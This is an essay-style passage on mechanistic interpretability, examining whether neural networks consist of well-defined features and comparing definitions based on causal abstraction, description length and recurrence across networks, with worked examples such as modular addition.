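Dennett recounts how the designer of a chess program said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet no part of the program explicitly encoded a rule to bring the queen out early. Dennett considers the usefulness of such a description more important than whether the program contains a matching representation.

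In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) asked where a chess program's preference for bringing its queen out early could be if the program did not state it. The preference could result from the order in which the program considers its pieces. Suppose it starts with the weaker ones and turns to stronger ones only when it finds no good move. If its scoring system rewards aggressive moves, which are rare at the start of a game, it will reject most early moves by the weaker pieces and turn to the queen too soon.

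The preference could also depend on the opponents. The program might use poor tactics to control the centre of the board, and good players might respond in a way that leaves only the queen to protect its knights. Cummins compares this to directions that list the left and right turns to a house, which lead to the right place only because of how the streets are laid out.

Finally, the program might just execute an instruction to move the queen early. Cummins argues that the program still would not believe that it should do so, because it could not use the instruction as a premise in reasoning or check it against evidence. Similarly, a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it but does not know a rule about stretching.

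Cummins notes, however, that a program whose text never mentions the queen may still construct the goal of moving it while it runs. For example, an instruction to bring out the highest-rated piece would create this goal early in the game. We therefore have to examine the running system as well as the program. In a neural network, the weights correspond roughly to the program and the activations to the data it creates. An autoencoder trained on activations could in principle find a goal that the network constructs as it runs, but it might find nothing if the preference came only from the order of operations, the opponents or an instruction that the network executes.

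Smith's own example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. It searches through possible continuations and uses a neural network to estimate how good the resulting positions are. A tiny version might examine four continuations after each of two moves. After move A, the network rates the resulting positions 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5. After move B, it rates them 0.9, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4. The averages are 0.65 and 0.5, so the program plays A.

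No single variable contains the reason why A is better. The highest-rated position even comes after B. The reason consists of all eight ratings, and a real search may involve vastly more. Someone who examined only the neural network would not find the reason, because the network evaluates one position at a time and never compares the two moves. Smith allows that the network may explicitly represent some facts about the strength of a position. But if the system chooses A because of a search 200 moves deep, the preference for A may not be explicit anywhere below the level of the whole system.

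One objection is that the program has to choose, so some variable must represent the choice. In the tiny version, the program compares two explicit numbers, the averages 0.65 and 0.5. Smith accepts this but answers that such a variable represents the decision and not the reasons for it. The direction that controls whether a language model refuses a request may be a variable of this kind. Knowing about it is useful but does not explain why the model refused a particular request. A second objection is that AlphaZero's reasons are scattered but not hidden, since a programmer could print out the whole search tree and read the ratings. This is true, but the printout would be a record of a process, and nobody would call it a feature.

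The example shows that a system can make good decisions for reasons that no single variable represents. It is much weaker evidence about language models. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model, and has said it is unclear whether a neural network that directly ranks chess moves does so explicitly or tacitly. Such examples can't show what share of a language model's knowledge is tacit.

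Feature-finding can also succeed without being complete. Researchers who want to find out whether a model represents deception, for instance, may only need to find one atom that does so. But they can conclude from a failed search that the model is incapable of deception only if something close to the strong form of the hypothesis is true. Smith regards this as the main practical consequence of the argument and does not think it invalidates existing work on autoencoders.

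### What understands the feature?

In a later review, Smith wrote that the essay should have been more confident and that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. Smith now thinks one objection was probably always fatal to versions of the hypothesis that include monosemanticity. Saying that a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it doesn't explain how the feature understands the concept. Philosophers call this kind of mistake the homunculus fallacy. For example, explaining vision by imagining a little person watching a screen inside the head doesn't explain how the little person sees.

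The original essay contained a milder version of this objection. Suppose someone asks how a model recognises Arabic, and the answer is that it has an Arabic atom. This is informative, but it postpones most of the explanation. Little is left to explain if the atom only responds to letters of the Arabic alphabet, but nearly everything is if it also responds to grammar.

Philosophers have used similar arguments against the language of thought. Laurence and Margolis (1997), in *Regress Arguments against the Language of Thought*, analyse several versions, all of which have the same structure. Applied to atoms, the argument would run as follows:

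1. The model understands Arabic text.
2. Researchers explain this with an atom that means "Arabic".
3. The atom's meaning also needs an explanation.
4. If the explanation is another meaningful atom, the same question arises again, without end.
5. If the explanation is something else, it could have explained the model's understanding directly, and the atom was unnecessary.

Laurence and Margolis reply that the last step works only if people introduced the inner representations solely to explain this one thing. Defenders of the language of thought had other reasons, such as the human ability to reason about hypothetical situations. Researchers also have other reasons to believe in atoms, since autoencoders can reconstruct activations from a few of them and steering along some changes a model's behaviour. Even if the model's understanding of Arabic had a more direct explanation, these findings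 would still need to be explained.

The fourth step is also less of a problem for a network than it may seem, because a network has a limited number of layers. An Arabic atom might depend on atoms for word endings, which might depend on atoms for letters, which depend on the input tokens, where the series ends. The connections between these atoms are arithmetic, and no further atom has to interpret them. Researchers who trace such connections treat finding the Arabic atom as the start of an explanation.

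However, if an atom gets its meaning from what activates it and what it affects, a list of labelled atoms does not completely describe the model. The description must also include the connections, which are a large part of the explanation. Smith draws a similar conclusion in the review, recommending that researchers study functions in order to understand representations, and not the other way round. The regress therefore seems to rule out the idea that a catalogue of labels could explain a model by itself. It is a less serious objection to a version of the hypothesis that also describes how the atoms interact, since the labels could briefly summarise what the circuits do.

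Smith's review also distinguishes a weaker view, the "atomic feature" model, which holds that atoms are the main format in which a network handles information but need not mean anything to people. This view avoids the regress because it does not use an atom's meaning to explain the network's understanding. Loop counters and ID vectors are also no longer exceptions. Smith finds this view more interesting and easier to defend, but still doubts that it is true. Evidence against it would be a mechanism that clearly did something useful but that researchers could not describe in terms of atoms. To test the view, researchers first need a way to decide which directions are atoms that does not depend on whether people can label them.

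## Defining a feature without reference to human understanding

Some papers define features in terms of human understanding. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025), for example, defines them as "human-interpretable properties" that a model's activations encode. Every feature is understandable under this definition, so no test could refute the claim that networks consist of understandable features. To find out whether people can understand the parts of a network, researchers first have to identify those parts by a standard that does not depend on human understanding.

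Barez and colleagues define a feature more technically as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts the presence of a concept and is causally relevant to it. This definition gives conditions for matching a structure to a concept, but somebody has to supply the concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four kinds of object that researchers call features: neurons, directions, autoencoder atoms and parts of circuits. Researchers can intervene on all of them, but they are only candidates, since a layer has infinitely many directions and nobody thinks each one is a feature.

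A definition of a feature that doesn't depend on human understanding should pass three tests. It should exclude something, since a definition that fits every direction doesn't help us find features. It should not be circular, meaning that we can apply it without already knowing the features. And it should pick out one set of features for each network, because otherwise questions such as how many features an autoencoder has missed have no definite answer. The third test is the hardest to pass. A definition that fails it might still be useful, but it could not support the idea of a complete catalogue of features.

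### Three definitions from 2022

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and were not confident in any of them.

The broadest definition counts any function of the input as a feature, so "French text" and "French text with an even number of commas" both qualify. Elhage and colleagues objected that the features they had observed seemed more special than this. They looked like basic abstractions for reasoning about the data, and the same ones formed in different models. "Cat" and "car" also seem to be two features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem to be mixtures. The definition doesn't distinguish between these pairs, because all four are functions of the input. The pairs also contain the same information, since the strengths of "cat" and "car" can be calculated from their sum and difference.

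The second definition limits features to properties that people understand. Elhage and colleagues rejected it because it would exclude cases like a chemical structure that AlphaFold might discover before chemists understand it. The definition also implies, oddly, that such a structure would become a feature once chemists understood it, even though the network had not changed.

"Toy Models of Superposition" (Elhage et al., 2022) uses a working definition of a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved lines, are the standard example because they appear in many vision models above a certain size. The definition does not mention people, so structure inside AlphaFold could qualify even if no one understood it.

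Elhage and colleagues called this definition "slightly circular". One reason to agree is that it uses the word "dedicate". We can't judge whether a neuron is dedicated to one property without knowing what counts as one property, which the definition should tell us. For example, InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron responds to two properties if cats and cars are the relevant ones, but it is dedicated to one if Cammarata is right that it responds to a pointed outline.

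They also explained in a footnote why the definition is hard to apply. Even a very large network may keep many of its features in superposition. If features differ in importance, any given feature should get its own neuron in a large enough network, but nobody knows how large. The definition therefore works for curve detectors, whose neurons researchers have already seen, but doesn't help with features seen only in superposition, which Elhage and colleagues considered much more common. If researchers trained a larger network and found no neuron for such a feature, they could not rule it out as a feature, because a still larger network might have one.

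Another difficulty is that the larger network may represent things differently from the smaller one. It might have room for a "red circle" neuron where the smaller one stores colour and shape separately. Its neurons would then be poor evidence about the parts that the smaller network uses.

### The primitives of the network's algorithm

Olah's comparison with computer memory suggests a definition that refers only to the network. If a network runs an algorithm, its features could be the algorithm's primitives, the basic quantities it calculates with. Smith's loop counter would then be a feature. But this definition works only if there is a fact about which algorithm the network runs.

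The best place to look for such a fact is a tiny network trained on a task with a known mathematical structure. Researchers have studied one such task, modular addition, in detail. It works like adding hours on a clock, where 7 + 8 = 3 because the numbers start again after 12. Researchers typically train the networks with a prime number, such as 59, in place of 12.

Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed one of these networks in 2023. It places each number a on a circle, as the pair (cos ka, sin ka), where the frequency k sets how many times the numbers go around. With 12 numbers and one turn, 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. These angles add up to 450°, which is the same as 90°, the position of 3. For each possible answer c, the network computes cos(k(a + b − c)), which is highest for the right answer, and adds up the results for several frequencies.

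The difficult part is what happens in between. An MLP layer has to combine the positions of a and b, although it can only compute weighted sums and replace negative values with zero. Researchers have given three accounts of how it does this:

1. The layer multiplies. This would be enough, because cos(k(a + b)) = cos ka cos kb − sin ka sin kb. But as Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explain, the 2023 analysis established what the layer outputs by running it on every possible input, and did not explain how a layer without a multiplication step could multiply.
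2. The layer subtracts squares. A later conjecture used the fact that xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. The neurons would approximate each square with straight segments, which ReLUs can do.
3. The layer approximates an integral. Yip and colleagues concluded that each neuron computes the area of one narrow rectangle under a curve, and that the sum of the rectangles gives the score.

Yip and colleagues studied networks in which the layer receives the average of the two positions. The average of the points at 210° and 240° lies in the direction of 225°, so the layer has to double the angle to reach 450°. Zhong and colleagues had described this method in 2023 and named it "pizza", to distinguish it from the "clock" method of the first account. They had also established the doubling by trying every input. The integral explains how the doubling happens:

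∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs over all angles φ from −π to π, and each neuron contributes the value at one angle. The right-hand side is the score the network needs. If this account is correct, the angle in a neuron's output weights should be twice the angle in its input weights. Yip and colleagues found almost exactly this in a layer of 512 neurons, and their interpretation also held in 150 other networks. They also used it to prove a limit on the layer's error from the weights alone, without running every input, which neither Nanda's nor Zhong's analysis could do.

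The original network did not average its inputs in this fixed way, so the integral does not directly refute the first account. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues came closer in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They examined trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of "clock" and "pizza". The representations in both were nearly identical and had the disc shape that results from adding two points on a circle. They also proved that a clock representation cannot arise under certain conditions, which their trained networks almost always met. They concluded that clock representations are possible in theory but do not occur naturally.

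Revisions like these are compatible with the network having a true algorithm. Scientists often replace a first account of a mechanism with a better one, and the integral was a better account. The definition has difficulty because some accounts can be true together. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe the same kind of network as narrowing down a list of answers. A number below 91 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. The network does something similar but approximate. Each neuron is active for a group of possible answers, and neurons with different frequencies together leave only one.

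The same layer could be described as doubling angles, as adding rectangles in order to double them, or as narrowing down a list of answers by doing so. Its primitives would be angles in the first description, rectangles in the second and groups of answers in the third. Similarly, a network that sorts red and blue eggs and cubes could have two features or four. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. In this extreme case, every neuron is a primitive. The definition therefore excludes very little until someone adds a rule for choosing the level of description.

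### Causal role

Causal abstraction is a formal theory of when a network counts as running an algorithm. Researchers write the algorithm as a graph of variables, then check whether changing a variable has the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding part of the network. On this approach, a feature is a part of the network that plays the causal role of one of the variables.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a task on which psychologists have tested children and chimpanzees. The task is to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does, and it outputs yes if the variables are equal.

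Suppose the first input has two squares, then a star and a moon. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the algorithm answers no. In another input, the first pair is a square and a circle, which don't match. If we copy the first variable from the second input into the first, neither pair counts as matching and the algorithm answers yes. Researchers then copy the activations that supposedly store this variable from one run of the network to the other, and check whether the network's answer also changes to yes. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree.

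To make the swap, researchers need to know which part of the activations corresponds to each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions does not by itself locate the variables. Researchers therefore use a mapping, a reversible function that rewrites the activations as a new list of the same length. They assign some entries of the new list to each variable and leave the rest unused. If the mapping changes nothing, each variable must be a group of neurons, while a rotation allows the variables to be directions. A nonlinear mapping could even separate two numbers that a network had stored in the decimal places of a single number. In a network trained on the matching task, researchers found no groups of neurons that fitted the algorithm, but they found the two variables with a rotation.

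This definition seems promising, since it does not mention people and it requires the network to use its features. Whether it excludes anything depends on the mapping. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no restriction on the mapping, a network that solves a task counts as running every algorithm for that task, given four further assumptions:

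- The number of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Each layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- At each layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit into it in the right order.

The second and third assumptions show how this can happen. Because every input produces a distinct pattern, a sufficiently complicated mapping can determine the input from its pattern and give each variable the value that the algorithm would compute. After a swap, the mapping can supply a pattern that leads to the algorithm's answer. The mapping therefore does the calculation, and the network only has to produce a different pattern for each input and be able to produce every answer.

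The theorem covers only networks that already solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues also experimented on networks that can't. One experiment used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm had a single variable for the order in which the names appear. With a nonlinear mapping, this algorithm matched perfectly to untrained Pythia language models with random weights. A linear mapping gave more sensible results. As one of the models trained, its fit to the algorithm rose roughly in step with its ability to do the task.

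Nonlinear mappings fitted poorly when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training, probably because the mappings had learned facts about particular names. In the matching task, an algorithm that copies the first object never fitted much better than chance, probably because the mapping was not powerful enough. These failures limit what researchers can find in practice, but a definition that allows any mapping still excludes almost nothing in principle.

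Allowing only linear mappings avoids the triviality, but it assumes the linear representation hypothesis, so researchers could not use the definition to test whether features are linear. It also doesn't guarantee that the network uses the variable. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with an invented grammatical rule that no competent model of English follows: masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The man next to the counter is" and "The woman next to the counter are".

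Suppose, however, that a network stores a number v that controls the verb, negative for singular and positive for plural. It also stores a number g for gender, −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman", which does not affect the verb. Both nouns are singular, so v is −1 for each. We can rewrite the two numbers as s = v + g and t = v − g. For "man", s is −4 and t is 2, and for "woman", s is 2 and t is −4. If we copy s from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence, both s and t are 2. Since v is half of s + t, it rises from −1 to 2, and the network will produce "are". The mapping passes the swap test for a rule the network does not follow, because it has joined two unrelated directions into one variable. The paper calls such a variable a parasite feature.

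Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a parasite of this kind in a Pythia model, using a mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They also found a more worrying case in Llama-3.1-8B, because researchers had seriously proposed the variable, which records whether to carry a one in two-digit addition. When the model adds 27 + 64, replacing the carry value with the one from 18 + 11 should make it answer 81 instead of 91, and with the right mapping it usually did. But removing the two dimensions that the mapping used lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Networks sometimes compensate for missing parts, so this is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model does not use the variable.

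Geiger and colleagues reply to the triviality theorem by separating implementation from explanation. They are inclined to accept that a network implements an algorithm under any mapping, because even a strange mapping would let someone control the network in the way the algorithm predicts. A good explanation must also predict what the network will do with new inputs. For example, if a child has learned the matching algorithm with shapes and faces, they should also be able to apply it to arrows. Geiger and colleagues add that the right restrictions on mappings may depend on the system and what we want to explain.

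The requirement to generalise can be stated without reference to human understanding, and it would rule out a mapping that works only for familiar names. But it has to be demanding, because the parasite mappings also worked on held-out examples, which had the same form as the training examples. The carry variable looked suspicious only under a different kind of test, such as removing the dimensions.

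### Shortest description

If several descriptions fit a network, another option is to choose the shortest. Minimum description length is a principle from statistics that measures a description by the number of bits needed to send it to someone else. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply it to autoencoders. The sender first transmits which atoms are active for each token and how strongly, and then the dictionary, which the receiver needs to rebuild the activations. For a large collection of text, the cost of the dictionary matters little, and the cost per token is at most about

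L × (B + log₂ D) bits

where L is the number of active atoms, D is the size of the dictionary and B is the number of bits for each strength. One autoencoder for GPT-2 has 25,000 atoms, of which 65 are active on average. With 7 bits per strength, it needs 1,405 bits per token. To send the model's 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits, although that would reproduce them exactly and the autoencoder loses some detail.

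The other extreme is a dictionary with one atom for every possible passage of 128 tokens. Only one atom is active at a time, so the dictionary is as sparse as possible, but identifying that atom takes about 2,000 bits. (The paper gives 13,993 bits, apparently because it multiplies two terms that its formula adds.) Minimising description length therefore rules out a dictionary like Funes's number system, which maximising sparsity alone would favour.

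Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits and compared those that reconstructed the images equally well. The sparsest had atoms that resembled whole digits, and the least sparse had atoms for small fragments. The autoencoder with the shortest description had atoms for pen strokes, which can appear in several digits. This is encouraging because the formula contains no term for strokes or for what people find natural.

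However, the shortest description depends on the data as well as the network. Suppose half of all texts are French, half are legal, and the two properties are independent. Two atoms, "French" and "legal", take 2 bits per text if we only send whether each is active. Three atoms, "French only", "legal only" and "both", take about 2.4 bits, so minimizing description length selects two atoms, while maximizing sparsity selects three. If we instead choose texts so that 45% are both French and legal, with half still French and half still legal, the three atoms take only about 1.6 bits, and "French legal text" becomes a feature even though the network hasn't changed.

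The result can also depend on the code. Suppose that Smith's network has three colours and three shapes, and that all nine combinations are equally common. If the sender reports separately whether each atom is active, six atoms for colours and shapes need about 5.5 bits per picture, while nine atoms for the combinations need about 4.5. Minimising description length then wrongly favours the nine atoms, as sparsity does. If the sender instead uses the fact that every picture has exactly one colour and one shape, both dictionaries need about 3.2 bits per picture, and the six atoms give the shorter total description because their dictionary is smaller. The principle thus gives a definite answer only after someone has fixed the data, the code and the permitted error. Even the theorem that guarantees a unique sparse dictionary under certain conditions assumes that features are the atoms of such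 a dictionary.

A short description of the activations may also include things that the network does not use. In the invented grammatical rule example, the unused number g would still need an atom, because nobody could reconstruct the activations without g. One possible solution is to look for a compact description of the computation and not just of the activations, as Yip and colleagues did with the integral in the modular-addition network. But doing this for a large model would be far harder.

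Ayonrinde and colleagues also require "independent additivity", which means that the explanation of several atoms together is the sum of their separate explanations. This requirement is partly mathematical, since any decoder that adds up its atoms meets it as far as the activations are concerned. But they justify it by a human limitation, which is that people can't keep the interactions between thousands of atoms in working memory. An algorithm whose parts only made sense in combination might have a shorter description that this condition would exclude.

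### Recurrence across networks

Elhage and colleagues were impressed that the same features form in different models, and this recurrence could itself be a criterion for what counts as a feature. A real feature would be one that reappears when researchers train another network from different random weights or with a different design. Accidents of one training run should not recur. A computer could look for matches between networks without anyone labelling the parts.

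Modular addition provides some of the clearest evidence. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies in which networks arranged the numbers in a circle. The "clock" and "pizza" networks had seemed to be a counterexample, because they were similar and trained on the same data but appeared to use unrelated methods. However, both were found to have the same disc-shaped representation. McCracken and colleagues found neurons that fit their common algorithm in both transformers and simpler networks, with one to four layers.

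But some properties differed between networks. Networks that receive the two numbers side by side, instead of adding their positions first, represent them as a torus (the surface of a ring), which needs four dimensions, while the disc needs two. The number of frequencies also varies. For the modulus 59, a network with one hidden layer learns all 29 possible frequencies, while transformers and deeper networks learn far fewer. To compare neurons with different frequencies, McCracken and colleagues first rearrange the numbers so that every neuron appears to have the same frequency.

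This rearrangement makes sense because the neurons perform the same function at different frequencies. But it also shows that whether a feature recurs across networks depends on what counts as the same feature. Many networks lack the feature "position on the circle at frequency 12", but all of them have the feature "position on a circle at some frequency". Researchers have to decide which differences matter before they can count matches, and that is close to deciding what the features are.

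A definition based on recurrence can also exclude variables that a network uses and include variables that it may not use. If one network learns an unusual variable and relies on it, the variable is part of its computation even if no other network has it, and it could matter a great deal to someone checking whether that network is safe. Many language models probably store the gender of a subject, but that does not show that they use it to choose a verb. Recurrence is more useful as evidence that a feature is not an accident than as a definition of a feature.

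The table compares the candidates on the three tests.

| A feature is ... | Does this exclude anything? | Can we apply it without circularity? | Does it pick out one set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| any function of the input | No | Yes | No |
| a property that people understand | Yes, including anything people do not yet understand | Yes, but "features are understandable" becomes true by definition | No, since "dog" and "greyhound" both qualify |
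| a property that gets a neuron in a large enough network | Yes, but a failed search proves nothing | Not fully, because "dedicate" assumes we know what one property is | Unclear, and the larger network may divide things differently |
| a primitive of the network's algorithm | Very little without a rule for the level of description | Only with an independent test of which algorithm the network runs | No, several levels can be correct |
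| a causal variable, with any mapping | Almost nothing | Yes | No |
| a causal variable, with linear mappings only | Yes, but it admits parasite features | Yes, but it assumes linearity | No |
| part of the shortest description | Yes | Yes | Only for fixed data, code and permitted error, and ties are possible |
| whatever recurs across networks | Yes, including variables that only one network uses | Only with a prior standard of sameness | Depends on that standard |

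## The view that features depend on the purpose of the description

No definition proposed so far picks out a single set of features for every network without further choices about the data, the code or the level of description. Many researchers think a better definition might solve this problem. Others conclude that a network's features depend on the purpose of the description as well as on the network itself. On this view, two researchers can divide the same layer differently and both be right. Some divisions are still worse than others, because a description can be wrong about what the network does.

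### Red and blue eggs and cubes

Suppose a network receives pictures of red eggs, blue eggs, red cubes and blue cubes, and has to name the object. One layer stores two numbers. The number c is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and s is +1 for a cube and −1 for an egg. The next layer computes four scores, and the network gives the answer with the highest one:

- red cube: c + s
- red egg: c − s
- blue cube: −c + s
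- blue egg: −c − s

For a red cube, the scores are 2, 0, 0 and −2, so the network answers correctly. Researchers who use twenty pictures to study the first layer could describe it in at least three ways.

Researchers could say that the network has two features, colour and shape. If the network were a compiled computer program, this would recover the variables in the original code. They could also say that it has four features, one for each type of object, since each type has its own direction in the activation space. Software testers do something similar when they divide a program's inputs into groups that the program should treat alike. Finally, researchers could list twenty features, one for each picture, and record how the network responds to each.

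All three descriptions are accurate for the twenty pictures. They range from memorised cases, through groups of similar inputs, to the variables of the algorithm. An atom in a language model could fall anywhere in this range. Researchers have firmly identified features as an algorithm's variables perhaps only in small networks trained on tasks such as modular addition.

A real network would probably use other clues as well. If most blue eggs in the training pictures were furry, it might also store furriness and use it as evidence for "blue egg". A description in terms of only colour and shape would leave this out. A "blue egg" atom could include the typical furriness of blue eggs, so the four-feature description might reconstruct the activations better, even though the network relies mostly on colour and shape.

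### What each description is good for

The description with two variables is the most useful for predicting how the network will respond to new inputs. Suppose none of the twenty pictures shows a red cube. Researchers who sort the pictures into groups will find only three, and can't use them to predict the network's answer to a red cube. If they have found c and s, they can work out the four scores and predict that the network will answer "red cube".

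Groups are useful for checking a network's behaviour. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether small changes to a picture can make the network give a wrong answer. If the activations are similar within each group and very different between groups, the researcher can examine four cases instead of every possible picture. Mathematicians often prove theorems the same way, by splitting them into cases. The check works even if the groups are not variables in the network's algorithm, but it does not cover pictures outside the groups.

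A list of individual cases is the right description when there is no rule to find. Nobody can calculate a celebrity's birthday from other facts, so a language model that gives many birthdays correctly has probably memorised them one by one. A list can also show exactly what a network does when there are few possible inputs. Addition modulo 59 has only 3,481 pairs of numbers, so a computer can try them all.

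### The "fat giraffe" criticism

Researchers can go wrong if they want the algorithm's variables but their method gives them groups. A criticism of sparse autoencoders, known to interpretability researchers as the "fat giraffe" example, describes how this could happen.

A hypothetical network draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers summarise the request in fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length. The next thirty layers use only these numbers to compute which shapes to draw. An autoencoder trained on the later layers would probably learn atoms for "giraffe" and "elephant", and with a larger dictionary it might learn one for "fat giraffe". Researchers might then conclude that the network draws a giraffe by using a giraffe feature, even though the later layers use only the fifty numbers. Someone who set these numbers to suitable values could make the network draw a unicorn,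 even if its training data contained no unicorns.

The autoencoder learns atoms for animals rather than attributes because this lowers the sparsity penalty. It would learn a "red circle" atom rather than separate atoms for colour and shape for the same reason. But variables that summarise a complicated situation well are often not sparse. A gas, for instance, always has both a temperature and a volume, which can occur in many combinations.

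This criticism is less damaging for language models than for the drawing network, because a language model deals with many subjects besides animals. These include Latin grammar, computer code and political opinions, which rarely all appear in the same passage. Even if the model uses fifty attributes for animals, they will be inactive on most text, and therefore sparse. An autoencoder also has a limited number of atoms. If it used a thousand of them for individual animals, it would have fewer left for everything else, so fifty attributes might be the better choice.

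Atoms may also reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the network has learned. Researchers can test this by training autoencoders on networks with random weights. In an early test on a small Pythia model, most of the atoms showed no obvious pattern. In later tests on Pythia models of many sizes, automatic labels often received similar scores for random and trained networks. One possible reason is that an atom that responds to a single word is easy to label, and even a random network passes on information about which word it received.

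*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data, where the true features were known because researchers had put them there. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. The figure may not carry over to language models, but it shows that an autoencoder can miss most of the true features even when they exist.

### Two divisions in one network

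Different parts of a network might divide the same activations in different ways, whereas the animal example is based on the assumption that attributes are the real variables and animals are not. Suppose a language model represents an animal's size along the direction (1, 0) and its furriness along (0, 1), and a bear has the activations (0.8, 0.6). A circuit that stores the fact that bears hibernate reads the activations along the bear direction. Another circuit, which stores the fact that furry animals can cause allergies, reads furriness.

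If researchers describe the activations in terms of animals, the hibernation circuit is simple, but the allergy circuit has a connection to every furry animal. If they use attributes instead, the allergy circuit is simple, but the hibernation circuit depends on a combination of attributes, perhaps fifty in a realistic model.

Putting both lists into one dictionary doesn't solve the problem. The activations for a bear are 0.8 × size + 0.6 × furriness, and they are also 1 × bear, so adding the two descriptions would count the activations twice. Researchers could halve all the strengths to correct the sum, but the halved strengths would no longer be the values the circuits respond to. Each circuit would also seem to get half its input from animal features and half from attribute features.

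One objection is that if the model represents a bear as just a sum of attributes, the attributes are the basic units and the model has no separate concept of a bear. It could not distinguish a bear from another animal with exactly the same attributes. This is a reasonable use of the word "basic", but a description in terms of attributes alone would leave out the fact that one particular combination has its own circuit.

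The example is hypothetical, and nobody knows how common such cases are. If they are common, the need for several descriptions comes from the network and not only from the people studying it. A researcher chooses which circuit to explain, but the circuit determines which division is simpler. This suggests finding the circuits first, perhaps by breaking down the weights, and then identifying the directions that each circuit reads from and writes to.

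### Dennett's real patterns

Dennett gave this kind of view a philosophical basis. He distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. The physical stance applies the laws of physics to the system's parts, and the design stance relies on what the parts are meant to do. The intentional stance treats the system as an agent with beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will do what such an agent would sensibly do.

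*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) compares three ways of predicting behaviour using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, someone could build a chess computer out of about ten trillion of these cells. An observer could predict its next move perfectly by applying the rule to every cell, or much faster by treating the arrangement as a computer running a program. Looking for a good chess move and assuming that the computer will play it would be faster still. This last method sometimes fails, because the program may play badly, but it takes far less work.

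Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a shorter description of the data. Suppose a picture has 900 black or white dots, which form regular bars except for ten dots of the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and then listing the ten exceptions, at about 10 bits each, takes far fewer. Dennett holds that such a pattern exists whether or not anyone can find it, and that creatures with different senses or interests might notice patterns that people miss.

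In the example of the eggs and cubes, a description by colour and shape could pass this test if there were enough pictures, and so could a description by four groups. A list that gives every picture its own name would not pass, because names alone save no space. Several descriptions of the same data can therefore pass the test, whereas minimum description length selects the shortest one.

Dennett also argues that two real patterns can conflict. Two people might each have a theory of what a third person believes and wants. Both theories predict her behaviour well, but they sometimes disagree, and when they do, sometimes one is right and sometimes the other. If the mistakes follow no pattern that could be used to improve either theory, Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact that makes one of them correct. The choice between them would be "up to the observer" and would depend on practical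 matters, such as how much effort each theory takes to use and how serious its errors are.

Engel (1995), in *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, objects that this notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate for Dennett's purposes, and that Dennett avoids discussing exactly how beliefs relate to more physical levels. The objection also applies to features, because a compact summary of a network's behaviour may leave open which parts of the network produce it. But researchers can investigate this much more easily in a network than in a brain, because they can read every weight and rerun the network after changing any part of it.

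Williams and colleagues apply a similar idea to interpretability. They question the assumption that a network has "One True Decomposition", and point out that biologists explain the same organism in terms of organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the real one. When an autoencoder with a larger dictionary splits one atom into several, this counts as a failure only if there is a single correct decomposition. They recommend judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention in a given context.

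### An airplane or a shiny tube?

Human judgement also affects what researchers say a feature means. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) discusses an image classifier that learned to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars. Its developers reported that it had also learned the concept "airplane", although nobody had trained it to name airplanes. They had compared the region of each picture that activated a neuron most strongly with regions that another program had labelled.

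The program could only choose from a fixed list of labels, so if the neuron responded to something not on the list, even the best match would be wrong. Philosophers of science call this the "bad lot" problem, where the best available explanation may be false because the true one was not considered. People could look at the regions instead, but the same region usually fits several concepts. Räz suggests that the network may register "a shiny tube with horizontal bars" where people see a plane, and concludes that it takes human interpretation to say that the network has learned "airplane".

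This argument is about the label, since the neuron and its effects on the output would be the same whatever people called it. Part of the problem is a lack of evidence, and Räz thinks combining several methods and using artificial images could help. For example, researchers could show the network a shiny pipe with bars but no wings or tail. If the neuron responded as strongly as it does to planes, "airplane" would be a poor label. Such tests can rule out many labels, but there may always be others that fit every picture anyone has tried.

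### How far the network settles the matter

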